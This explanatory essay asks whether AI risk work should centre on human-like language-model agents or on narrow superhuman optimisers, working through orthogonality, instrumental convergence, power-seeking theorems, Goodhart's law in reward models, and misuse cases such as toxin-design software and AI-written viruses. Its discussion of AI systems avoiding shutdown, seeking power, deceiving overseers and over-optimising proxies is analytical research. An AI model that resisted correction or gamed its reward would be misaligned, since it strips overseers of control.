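# Human-like agents or narrow superhuman optimisers: which kind of AI system should be central to AI risk?

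## What is being compared, and how do the two kinds of system differ?

Research on AI risk studies how AI systems could cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Researchers disagree about which kind of system should come first in their work. Some focus mainly on human-like agents, which reason in words, show something like motives and a character, and go about a task roughly as an employee would. Others focus mainly on optimisers, which search for whatever scores highest on an objective, with superhuman skill and no human-like motives. This choice affects which experiments they think are worth running and which safeguards they think are sufficient.

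People often frame the dispute as a choice between "human-like agents" and "narrow superhuman optimisers". Each label combines properties that need not occur together. For example, a system can be superhuman without being narrow, or be an agent without resembling a person. The comparison involves at least five properties: resemblance to humans, agency, breadth of competence, level of capability, and how the system acquired its capability.

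### Five properties that can vary separately

Resemblance to humans concerns a system's motives, reasoning and conduct, not what it is made of. Agency is harder to define. An agent is generally understood as a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes in the world, usually over many steps. But in *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition, and they treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

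Most computer scientists leave human likeness out of their definitions of an AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions, and only one, written for simulated townspeople, requires believable human behaviour. The paper's own account does not require human-like mental states. For example, a robot can cross a room and carry out a complicated job there without beliefs that resemble a person's.

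AI systems range in breadth from narrow ones, competent in one domain, to general ones, competent across most kinds of cognitive task, and the border between them is blurry. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, because biologists can adapt such models to many problems about molecules. AlphaFold 3 is still very narrow compared with a chatbot.

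Capability means how well a system performs compared with people. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists chess, Go, shogi (Japanese chess) and protein-structure prediction among the tasks where AI has clearly passed the best humans. It also notes that computers have long outperformed people at arithmetic, so superhuman performance alone is little evidence of danger.

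The last property is where the capability comes from. In imitation learning, a system learns to do what a person would do in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Both methods adjust a system to improve some number, so in a loose sense all training is optimisation. But the number measures closeness to human behaviour in imitation learning and results in reinforcement learning.

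The table compares six systems on all five properties. A feed-ranking system decides which posts or videos a social-media user sees first. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

| System | Resemblance to humans | Agency | Breadth | Capability | Source of the capability |
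|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very little | Only inside the game | One game | Far above the best players | Hand-written rules and search, or optimisation through self-play |
| Protein-structure predictor | None | None; it returns a structure | One family of scientific tasks | Above the best scientists | Fitting to structures measured in laboratories |
| Feed-ranking system | None | Slight; it affects users constantly, one ranking at a time | One task | Beyond people in speed and scale | Optimisation for clicks, viewing time and similar signals |
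| Chatbot | Strong in conversation | Slight; it answers and waits | Most subjects people write about | Uneven; expert level on many tests | Imitation of text, then optimisation for approval and correct answers |
| Language-model agent | Strong in language; disputed in motives | High | Most work done on a computer | Uneven; above experts on some tasks | Imitation, then a growing share of optimisation |
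| Paperclip maximiser (imagined) | None in its motives | Complete | Practically every field | Far above the best humans | Unspecified |

No two columns in the table rise and fall together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found something similar when they scored four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, scored 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, scored lower on autonomy (2) and higher on generality (3). Waymo's self-driving car scored 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity and 2 for generality, so it is strongly agentic but neither broad nor much like a person. The scores are the two researchers' judgements, and the language models among the four are several generations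 old. Still, the scores show that agency and breadth don't always go together in products people already use.

The chatbot and the agent have separate rows in the table, but the same underlying model can be either, depending on the software around it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes when developers give it tools, memory or access to new environments. Similarly, a protein predictor lacks agency because of how it is used as well as how it is designed. It gives an answer, and people decide what to do with it. Advocates of "tool AI" would like more systems to work this way.

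### Two senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its competence, meaning that it can do only one kind of thing. It can also be narrow in its goal, meaning that everything it does serves one end. A chess engine is narrow in both ways. A self-driving car is narrow in competence, but it has to balance safety, speed and passengers' comfort. The paperclip maximiser has a single goal but broad competence.

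Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the most gifted people in almost everything the mind can do, including scientific invention, wisdom and social skill. He excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it was smart only at chess. He mentioned "domain-specific" superintelligences as a topic worth exploring, but then set them aside. More than twenty years later, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also excluded systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo.

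The paperclip scenario depends on the machine having broad abilities. To turn the Earth into paperclip factories and resist every attempt to change its goal, it has to understand engineering, people and its own situation. A chess engine has no representation of its operators or its off switch, and it only produces chess moves, however single-mindedly it follows its objective.

The paperclip maximiser fits neither side of the choice as people usually put it, because it is too general to be a narrow optimiser and its motives are too strange for a human-like agent. An argument that it would be catastrophic therefore does not show that a protein predictor or a feed-ranking system would be, and anyone who thinks systems with one superhuman skill are a major danger needs a separate argument. Nor does the good record of chess engines show that a general system with a single goal would be safe.

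### How developers make a language-model agent

Today's assistants and agents start from a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network consists of many simple processing units joined by connections, whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of developing these systems.

Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, the network predicts how each passage continues, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People wrote most of the text, so the best prediction is usually what a person would have written next. Pre-training is in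 effect imitation learning on a very large scale. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge and can continue a text in almost any voice, but it is not yet an assistant.

Post-training turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. The model is still learning by imitation, but from better examples. Then comes reinforcement learning, which has two main forms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. The second form has done much to produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks,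 Lindsey and Olah, 2026) holds that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

The last stage turns the model into an agent. Developers use ordinary software, called scaffolding, to connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line and to a memory that outlasts a single exchange. A user states a goal. The model writes a plan and a first command, the scaffolding runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This loop may run for many hours without anyone watching each step.

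### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, came about without any of the imitation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and nothing else. Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a forecast of the final result, *v*. A search procedure uses both to explore promising continuations and arrives at an improved set of move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides of a game this way. At the end the rules supply the score *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the weights, *θ*, to reduce this quantity:

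*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is large when the network's forecast of the result was wrong. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found. The third, scaled by a constant *c*, keeps the weights small. The formula does not refer to what a human player would do.

AlphaZero played at random at first. After four hours of training it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program that then relied on evaluation rules refined by human experts. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

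AlphaZero's learning method is general, but each network it produces is narrow. Silver and colleagues used the same method to master chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero also rediscovered, on its own, the twelve openings most popular with human players. Some resemblance to people can therefore arise without imitation, because people had already found good moves.

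Language-model agents still differ from narrow optimisers, but less sharply than they once did. In the AI Frontiers essay *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), Peter Salib and a co-author compare the training of reasoning models on checkable problems to the training of AlphaZero, and conclude that such models are no longer pure imitators. Current agents are first trained to imitate people and then substantially optimised for results. Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the human character survives that optimisation, which is an empirical question.

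### From abstract maximisers to language-model agents

The older picture of the dangerous system dates from when machine learning did little more than rank search results and recognise patterns. With no advanced AI to examine, writers such as Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned about goal-seeking machines in general. They argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue similar means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown (instrumental convergence). The paperclip maximiser was meant to stop readers from picturing a superintelligence as a kind of person, which Bostrom warned against because he thought it caused many misconceptions.

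Then the most capable systems came to be those that learn from human writing. They converse, explain themselves and appear to have vaguely human aims, which, according to AI Frontiers, the earlier writers had not foreseen. As developers added reasoning and tools, attention moved to language-model agents. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. Like the paperclip maximiser, such systems are agents with broad abilities, but this description no longer assumes that they have a single, alien goal.

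### Two routes to catastrophe

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as they intend, for instance to break into computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Loss of control is harm that occurs because people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and focuses on active loss of control, in which a system works against the people overseeing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch them in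 time.

Misuse and loss of control require different things of a system. In misuse, a person supplies the aim and carries out the plan, so the system need not be human-like or have any agency, and a single skill may be enough. Active loss of control requires much more. The international report lists abilities such as long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and recognising a test, and adds that the system must tend to use these abilities against human control and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Chess engines and protein predictors lack these abilities. Passive loss of control depends mostly on how far people come to rely on a system, so even a feed-ranking system that makes no plans could contribute to it.

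Misuse can also lead to loss of control. A person might instruct a capable agent to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free. At some point, even that person would no longer be able to withdraw the instruction.

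## Why might a powerful optimiser be dangerous without any human-like motives?

The classic argument for AI risk starts from the premise that a system pursues some goal very capably. The system need not feel anger or ambition, or wish to be free. The argument is meant to show that most goals, pursued capably enough, would bring the system into conflict with people. It concerns loss of control rather than misuse.

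In a 2008 passage quoted in the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a huge map of all possible minds. Humans fill a tiny circle in one corner, all biological life fills a slightly larger circle around it, and the rest is "the space of minds-in-general". He argued that with so many possible minds, we have no right to predict an artificial one by analogy with a human one. So we can't assume that a machine would hate people or that it would feel sympathy for them.

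If human psychology is no guide to such a mind, predictions about it need another basis. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and later Nick Bostrom proposed basing them on the logic of pursuing goals, whatever those goals are.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, Gallow says a machine of any intelligence could have the sole final goal of making paperclips, dancing the Macarena or reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron.

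The orthogonality thesis removes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see for itself what is worth wanting. But the thesis is only about which goals are possible, and it does not show that developers will end up with machines that have strange goals. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

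In 2012, Bostrom argued that several things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and he listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. Even a machine that only calculated digits of pi could use more computers, and would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off. People could get in its way, and their bodies contain matter it could use.

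*Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, illustrates the reasoning with a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can infer that someone built them for a purpose, because some means are recognisable even when the end is unknown.

### A power-seeking theorem in miniature

For years this argument was made only in words, and sceptics suspected that it tacitly assumed human instincts. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to test it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their result is easiest to see in a very small case.

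Suppose an agent can move to any one of four end states and must then stay there. One is shutdown, and in the other three it makes paperclips, calculates pi or tidies a house for ever. Let a goal be a ranking of the four states from best to worst, without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible goals, and shutdown comes first in only 6 of them. An agent that always picks its top-ranked state will therefore avoid shutdown under three goals out of four. With a hundred end states, it will avoid shutdown under 99 goals out of 100. Most goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one of the available states, even though none of these goals places any value on survival for its own sake.

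Turner and colleagues proved a general version for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the shuffles that favour one particular end state never outnumber those that favour ending up somewhere else. "Most goals" here means most shuffles.

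They also defined power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*∗(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*∗ is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards, with each later step discounted by a factor *γ*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over possible goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the total finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice of two permanent end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three end states, the power is 3/4.

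The proof covers agents that act optimally in a finite world. Real systems learn imperfect behaviour and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such systems, but have not proved it. They also conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents would seize resources at other agents' expense.

### How much rests on the random draw

The figure of three in four comes from treating every ranking as equally likely, but developers do not choose goals at random. Suppose their training makes the agent rank shutdown first, when people ask for it, 95 times in 100. With the same four end states and 24 possible rankings, the agent would then avoid shutdown 5 times in 100. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good goals, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

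The count also depends on how the world is divided into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If nine such states replace shutdown in the miniature, nine of the twelve end states are harmless, and three goals in four favour ending in one of them.

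Thorstad sees a dilemma. If counting states is a good way to predict an agent's behaviour, developers can remove the danger by giving their systems a Dreamland. If it is a bad way, because an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in nine ways is much the same as being switched off, then it is not good evidence that agents resist shutdown.

Thorstad makes a related point with the example of helping an old lady across the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more ways to shuffle the numbers that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime, because that depends on the process that formed his values.

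This criticism of the step from "most shuffles" to "most AI systems" seems right. The theorem is better read as describing what happens when nothing has settled the agent's goal. Training may settle a great deal, but it can leave gaps. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such errors shrink as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. The dispute then depends on how closely training fixes goals, and a theorem about shuffles can't show that.

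### Goodhart's law

An optimiser can also end up with a bad goal because of what its developers measure, rather than by chance. Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they optimise a proxy, such as clicks, test results or human approval. Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Let *V* be the true value of an option and *X* the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system examines many options and picks the one with the highest *U*. Because value and error vary equally, the true value of the chosen option is, on average, half its score.

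The highest-scoring of 100 options has an expected proxy score of about 3.5 and an expected true value of about 1.8. For the highest-scoring of a million, those figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. In this version of Goodhart's law, stronger optimisation makes the proxy overstate the true value by more, but the true value still rises.

The outcome is different if very large errors are more common. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*². Among a million options, the largest error will typically be around a thousand, while hardly any true value exceeds 5. The top-scoring option therefore ranks first because of its error, and its true value is close to what a random pick would give.

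| Options examined | Expected true value of the winner, normal error | Expected true value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.003 |

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for error that is independent of true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, meaning that its extreme values are much less rare, the expected true value of options that pass a threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, expected true value grows without limit, provided true value has no upper limit.

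Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, scores a language model's answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and hope that this will keep the scores in line with the answers' true value. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A language model can behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an answer that the reward model enormously overrates. Its average score can then be as high as you like, with no gain in true value.

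When they sampled scores from two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but the theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they think real errors are not. In their example, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy only for middling ones, where the error is light-tailed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores still come almost entirely from middling options with large positive errors, and the expected true value of a top scorer drops to zero.

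One remedy is to cap the reward so that no single error can dominate. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can create a new error. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming ruinous.

In these models, the worst that optimisation does is return true value to where it started, which is less than catastrophe. For optimisation to do harm, raising the proxy has to use up something people value, such as money, attention or land, and the system has to control enough of it. Goodhart's law explains why a goal may be slightly wrong and why hard optimisation exposes the mistake, but the scale of the damage depends on what the optimiser can control.

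### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is not going to try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already making assumptions about the agent's desires.

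Thorstad also argues that a catastrophe requires agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly any seek to rule the world. Evidence that power is useful supports only the weakest claim about agents, which is that they would want some power.

Gallow tested the thesis with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. He proved that in a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This is consistent with the three-in-four result. Sia is as likely to choose shutdown as making paperclips, but if the alternative to shutdown is a position from which she can still pick any of three other outcomes, she will choose shutdown only if she prefers it to all three, which happens one time in four.

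He found that even when Sia's desires are random, she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationally pursuing a goal does not even require an agent to preserve it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

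Keeping options open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

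In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis against both philosophers. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals will probably choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it.

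Most real choices are less clear-cut. Suppose there are four outcomes again, and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent whose only goal is to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent whose only goal is to reach one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position gives more power for every goal, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires some knowledge of its goal.

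Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Convergence may predict little in a world like today's, where even the strongest have rivals and grabbing power is risky. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. But he does not claim that real systems' goals will be anything like random.

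The three philosophers disagree less than they first appear to. All of them accept that power is often useful, and none believes that decision theory alone makes catastrophe the default. The rest of the argument that catastrophe is the default has to come from facts about training and about how much power an AI system could realistically get.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

These theorems describe agents that consistently maximise something. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) asks whether useful AI systems would be like that. She imagines a range of systems that begins with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat with a better algorithm and then one that also controls the windows. A system far along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire.

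Many useful systems could sit near the modest end. A machine made of a vast number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. Another might run a shop much as a person would, with plans and forecasts, but its plans would never include manipulating everyone's brains, because that is not part of the pattern it learned. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents". She also expects customers to prefer them if all-out maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

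Grace acknowledges that commercial incentives can also favour more goal-directed systems. Such systems take over the work of deciding what to do next, and people will pay for that. Side effects that fall on others will not deter the buyer. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argues that training by trial and error itself pushes systems towards ruthless maximising. Grace also thinks people may already be goal-directed enough to be alarming, so a system need not be a perfect maximiser to cause trouble.

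Grace's other main objection is that small errors in an AI system's values may not matter much. People disagree with one another about values, and a future shaped by someone else's values is not usually a catastrophe. Some range of values close to human ones must therefore be good enough, and training might produce values within that range. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. If an AI system's values left out boredom, for instance, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace responds by comparing values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. People make that kind of mistake when they draw from memory or write a list of values by hand.

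The comparison is good evidence that a network can learn a complicated human concept, but weaker evidence about what happens when another process searches hard for whatever scores highest on that concept. A face generator produces typical faces, for which the learned model is accurate, whereas an optimiser looks for an extreme. As the numbers above show, an error that hardly matters for an option picked at random can decide which of a million options wins. So Grace's objection is strong for a system that imitates people, but weakens the harder a system optimises. Thorstad's evidence has a similar limit. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cancer cure faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model had learned the right answer, but not what a system would do after long training on results alone.

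Grace also doubts that a system only slightly cleverer than people could overpower them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and adding one more genius did not make it quick. Human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at both, so her objection bears more on how fast they could gain power than on whether they could.

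### What a chess engine lacks

A chess engine is a useful test of the argument because it fully meets some of the conditions. It plays far better than any human, has one goal, and will sacrifice any amount of material to achieve it. It also displays instrumental convergence. In most positions it keeps its king safe, gains material and gives its pieces room to move, because these help with almost any plan. Yet nobody fears that it will stop its owner from closing the program.

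The power-seeking theorem defines an agent's power as its ability to reach states within its decision problem. For a chess engine, those states are positions on a board, so they don't include the owner switching off the computer. Turner and colleagues apply their result to the video game Pac-Man, where agents with most goals avoid the ghosts because being caught ends the game and closes off thousands of possible futures. But this gives the agents no reason to protect the computer they run on, because its destruction is not a state in the game.

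The argument applies to the real world only if a system's decision problem includes the real world. Its actions must be able to affect people and machines outside its task. Its model must represent its own situation, including the people who can stop it and what they are likely to do. Its objective must also depend on outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. Grace illustrates this last condition with a person who wants above all to win the timed chess game in front of them, and so has no reason to leave to gather resources for better chess later.

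A chess engine has none of these, and adding only one would change little. If it were connected to the internet but its model still covered only chess, it could not work out what to do there. If it understood people well but could output only legal moves, it could do very little with that understanding. Greater skill at chess would not supply what is missing, because even a program a thousand times stronger would still be searching the same set of positions.

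The imagined disasters assume a machine with broad abilities. In an example from Stuart Russell that Thorstad quotes, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible reads the whole medical literature and then gives tumours to every living person in order to test its drugs. Like the paperclip maximiser, this machine has a single goal, but it needs broad abilities to get access to billions of people and overcome their resistance. The argument does not also require an alien mind, because the same theorems would apply to a broadly capable agent with quite human reasoning if it pursued some long-term goal consistently enough.

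Harm through Goodhart's law requires only an imperfect proxy, a powerful search and people who act on the results. The system doesn't have to know that people exist. A feed-ranking program that optimises for clicks can find posts that people click on and later regret, even though it has no plan and no interest in staying switched on. Its designers can turn it off whenever they choose, but it can still do harm if many people see its output before anyone notices the error, or before its owners are willing to give up the clicks.

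Extreme skill at one task is therefore no reason to expect a narrow optimiser to resist human control. It is a reason to check carefully what the system is optimising. The more options the system can search, the more closely its target has to match what people want. The harm a mistake can do depends on the task, since a bad drug design could kill people while a bad chess move only loses a game. And if developers build a narrow optimiser into an agent that understands the world and can act in it, the combined system may meet all the conditions for resisting control that a chess engine fails.

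## How much harm could a system do that is superhuman at one task only?

A program that designs molecules is no more likely to act against its owners than a chess engine is. But people can use such a program to do harm, or come to depend on it in ways its designers didn't plan for. Researchers disagree about how much harm this could cause.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, offer a scale for judging the severity of harm. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today, over a wide area but still allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover. Their historical examples of catastrophes include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They also divide risks by cause. The causes they list include misuse, misalignment,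 in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not want, and systemic harm, which comes from many people and systems interacting and can occur without anyone intending it.

### The case that one dangerous skill is enough

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that many serious risks don't depend on general intelligence. Claiming that AI must be general to be a serious danger makes the risks easy for sceptics to dismiss, because nobody agrees on what general intelligence is or when it will arrive. An expert with bad intentions who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, and damaging cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. AI has so far advanced unevenly, so the article predicts that the first dangers to whole societies will come from systems that are "superhuman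 in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It concedes that loss of control does depend on general AI.

Some of the article's examples involve language models that can discuss almost anything rather than narrow systems. It mentions the flattery of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, which may have contributed to several suicides, and the effect of language models on translators' jobs. These examples show that a single ability can do harm before a system matches people at everything, but they don't show that a system with only that ability would do the same harm.

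The AI researcher Richard Ngo has surveyed the risks that don't depend on AI systems being autonomous agents with general abilities, an exercise he called very speculative. He ended with four matters to watch: global totalitarianism, war between great powers, misuse, and the treatment of AI systems that might deserve moral concern. The last is about harm to AI systems rather than harm they cause.

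Ngo argues that machines could reduce the number of people a totalitarian regime needs. A dictator depends on others to watch the population and enforce orders, and those people can refuse. The more of this work machines do, the smaller the ruling group can be. In the extreme case, one person could rule the world permanently. Rulers whom nobody could overthrow could also behave much worse than most dictators have. None of the machines has to be a general agent. A program that recognises faces and another that reads messages would each take over part of the work, although Ngo assumes that the technology as a whole is advanced enough to give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else.

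AI could make war between great powers more likely by upsetting nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A program that could reliably find missile submarines would threaten that ability even if it could do nothing else. New weapons might also be cheaper to build than nuclear ones, or favour the attacker more. Ngo points out that nuclear weapons are easy enough to build that rivals can deter each other, but hard enough that they have not spread everywhere, and the next weapon may not have both properties.

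In all these cases, people already have the ambition, and the narrow system removes an obstacle to it. The resulting harm depends on how much that obstacle was preventing and on what other obstacles remain.

### Designing toxins and viruses

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, and outside co-authors published a study showing that software for designing medicines can also be used to design poisons. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland had invited the company to speak about misuse, which its researchers said they had never considered. Their software normally steered away from toxic molecules, and they changed it to seek them out instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a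 nerve agent and some new molecules that appeared even more toxic. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that this took under six hours.

The people running the software gave it the harmful aim, and it optimised for that aim just as it had for the old one. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the study did not establish how many would work. Goodhart's law is a reason to trust the most extreme predictions least.

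Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear unreasonable, since the world already had enough chemical warfare agents. If he is right, a longer list of candidates adds little to the danger. The original study also raised concerns about how easily someone could get such a molecule made. Many companies make molecules to order, and the study found few checks to stop someone from ordering a new and extremely toxic one. It recommended that developers share such models through a controlled interface, and it called for a hotline for reporting people who try to develop toxic molecules.

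A biological design tool could contribute to a far larger disaster than a chemical one, because a virus, unlike a poison, can spread without further help from the attacker. In a 2025 report, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that AI tools could already design toxins, but that the resulting threats would probably stay local.

The same report was fairly reassuring about viruses. According to Fuller's (2025) summary, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, no available AI tool could design a new virus, the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so, and physically making a designed virus remained a significant barrier. Part of that assessment is now out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that scientists at the Arc Institute in California had tested 285 complete virus genomes written by Evo, an AI model trained on genetic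 sequences. Sixteen of them, or about 6%, produced working viruses, and some of these multiplied faster than the natural virus they resembled.

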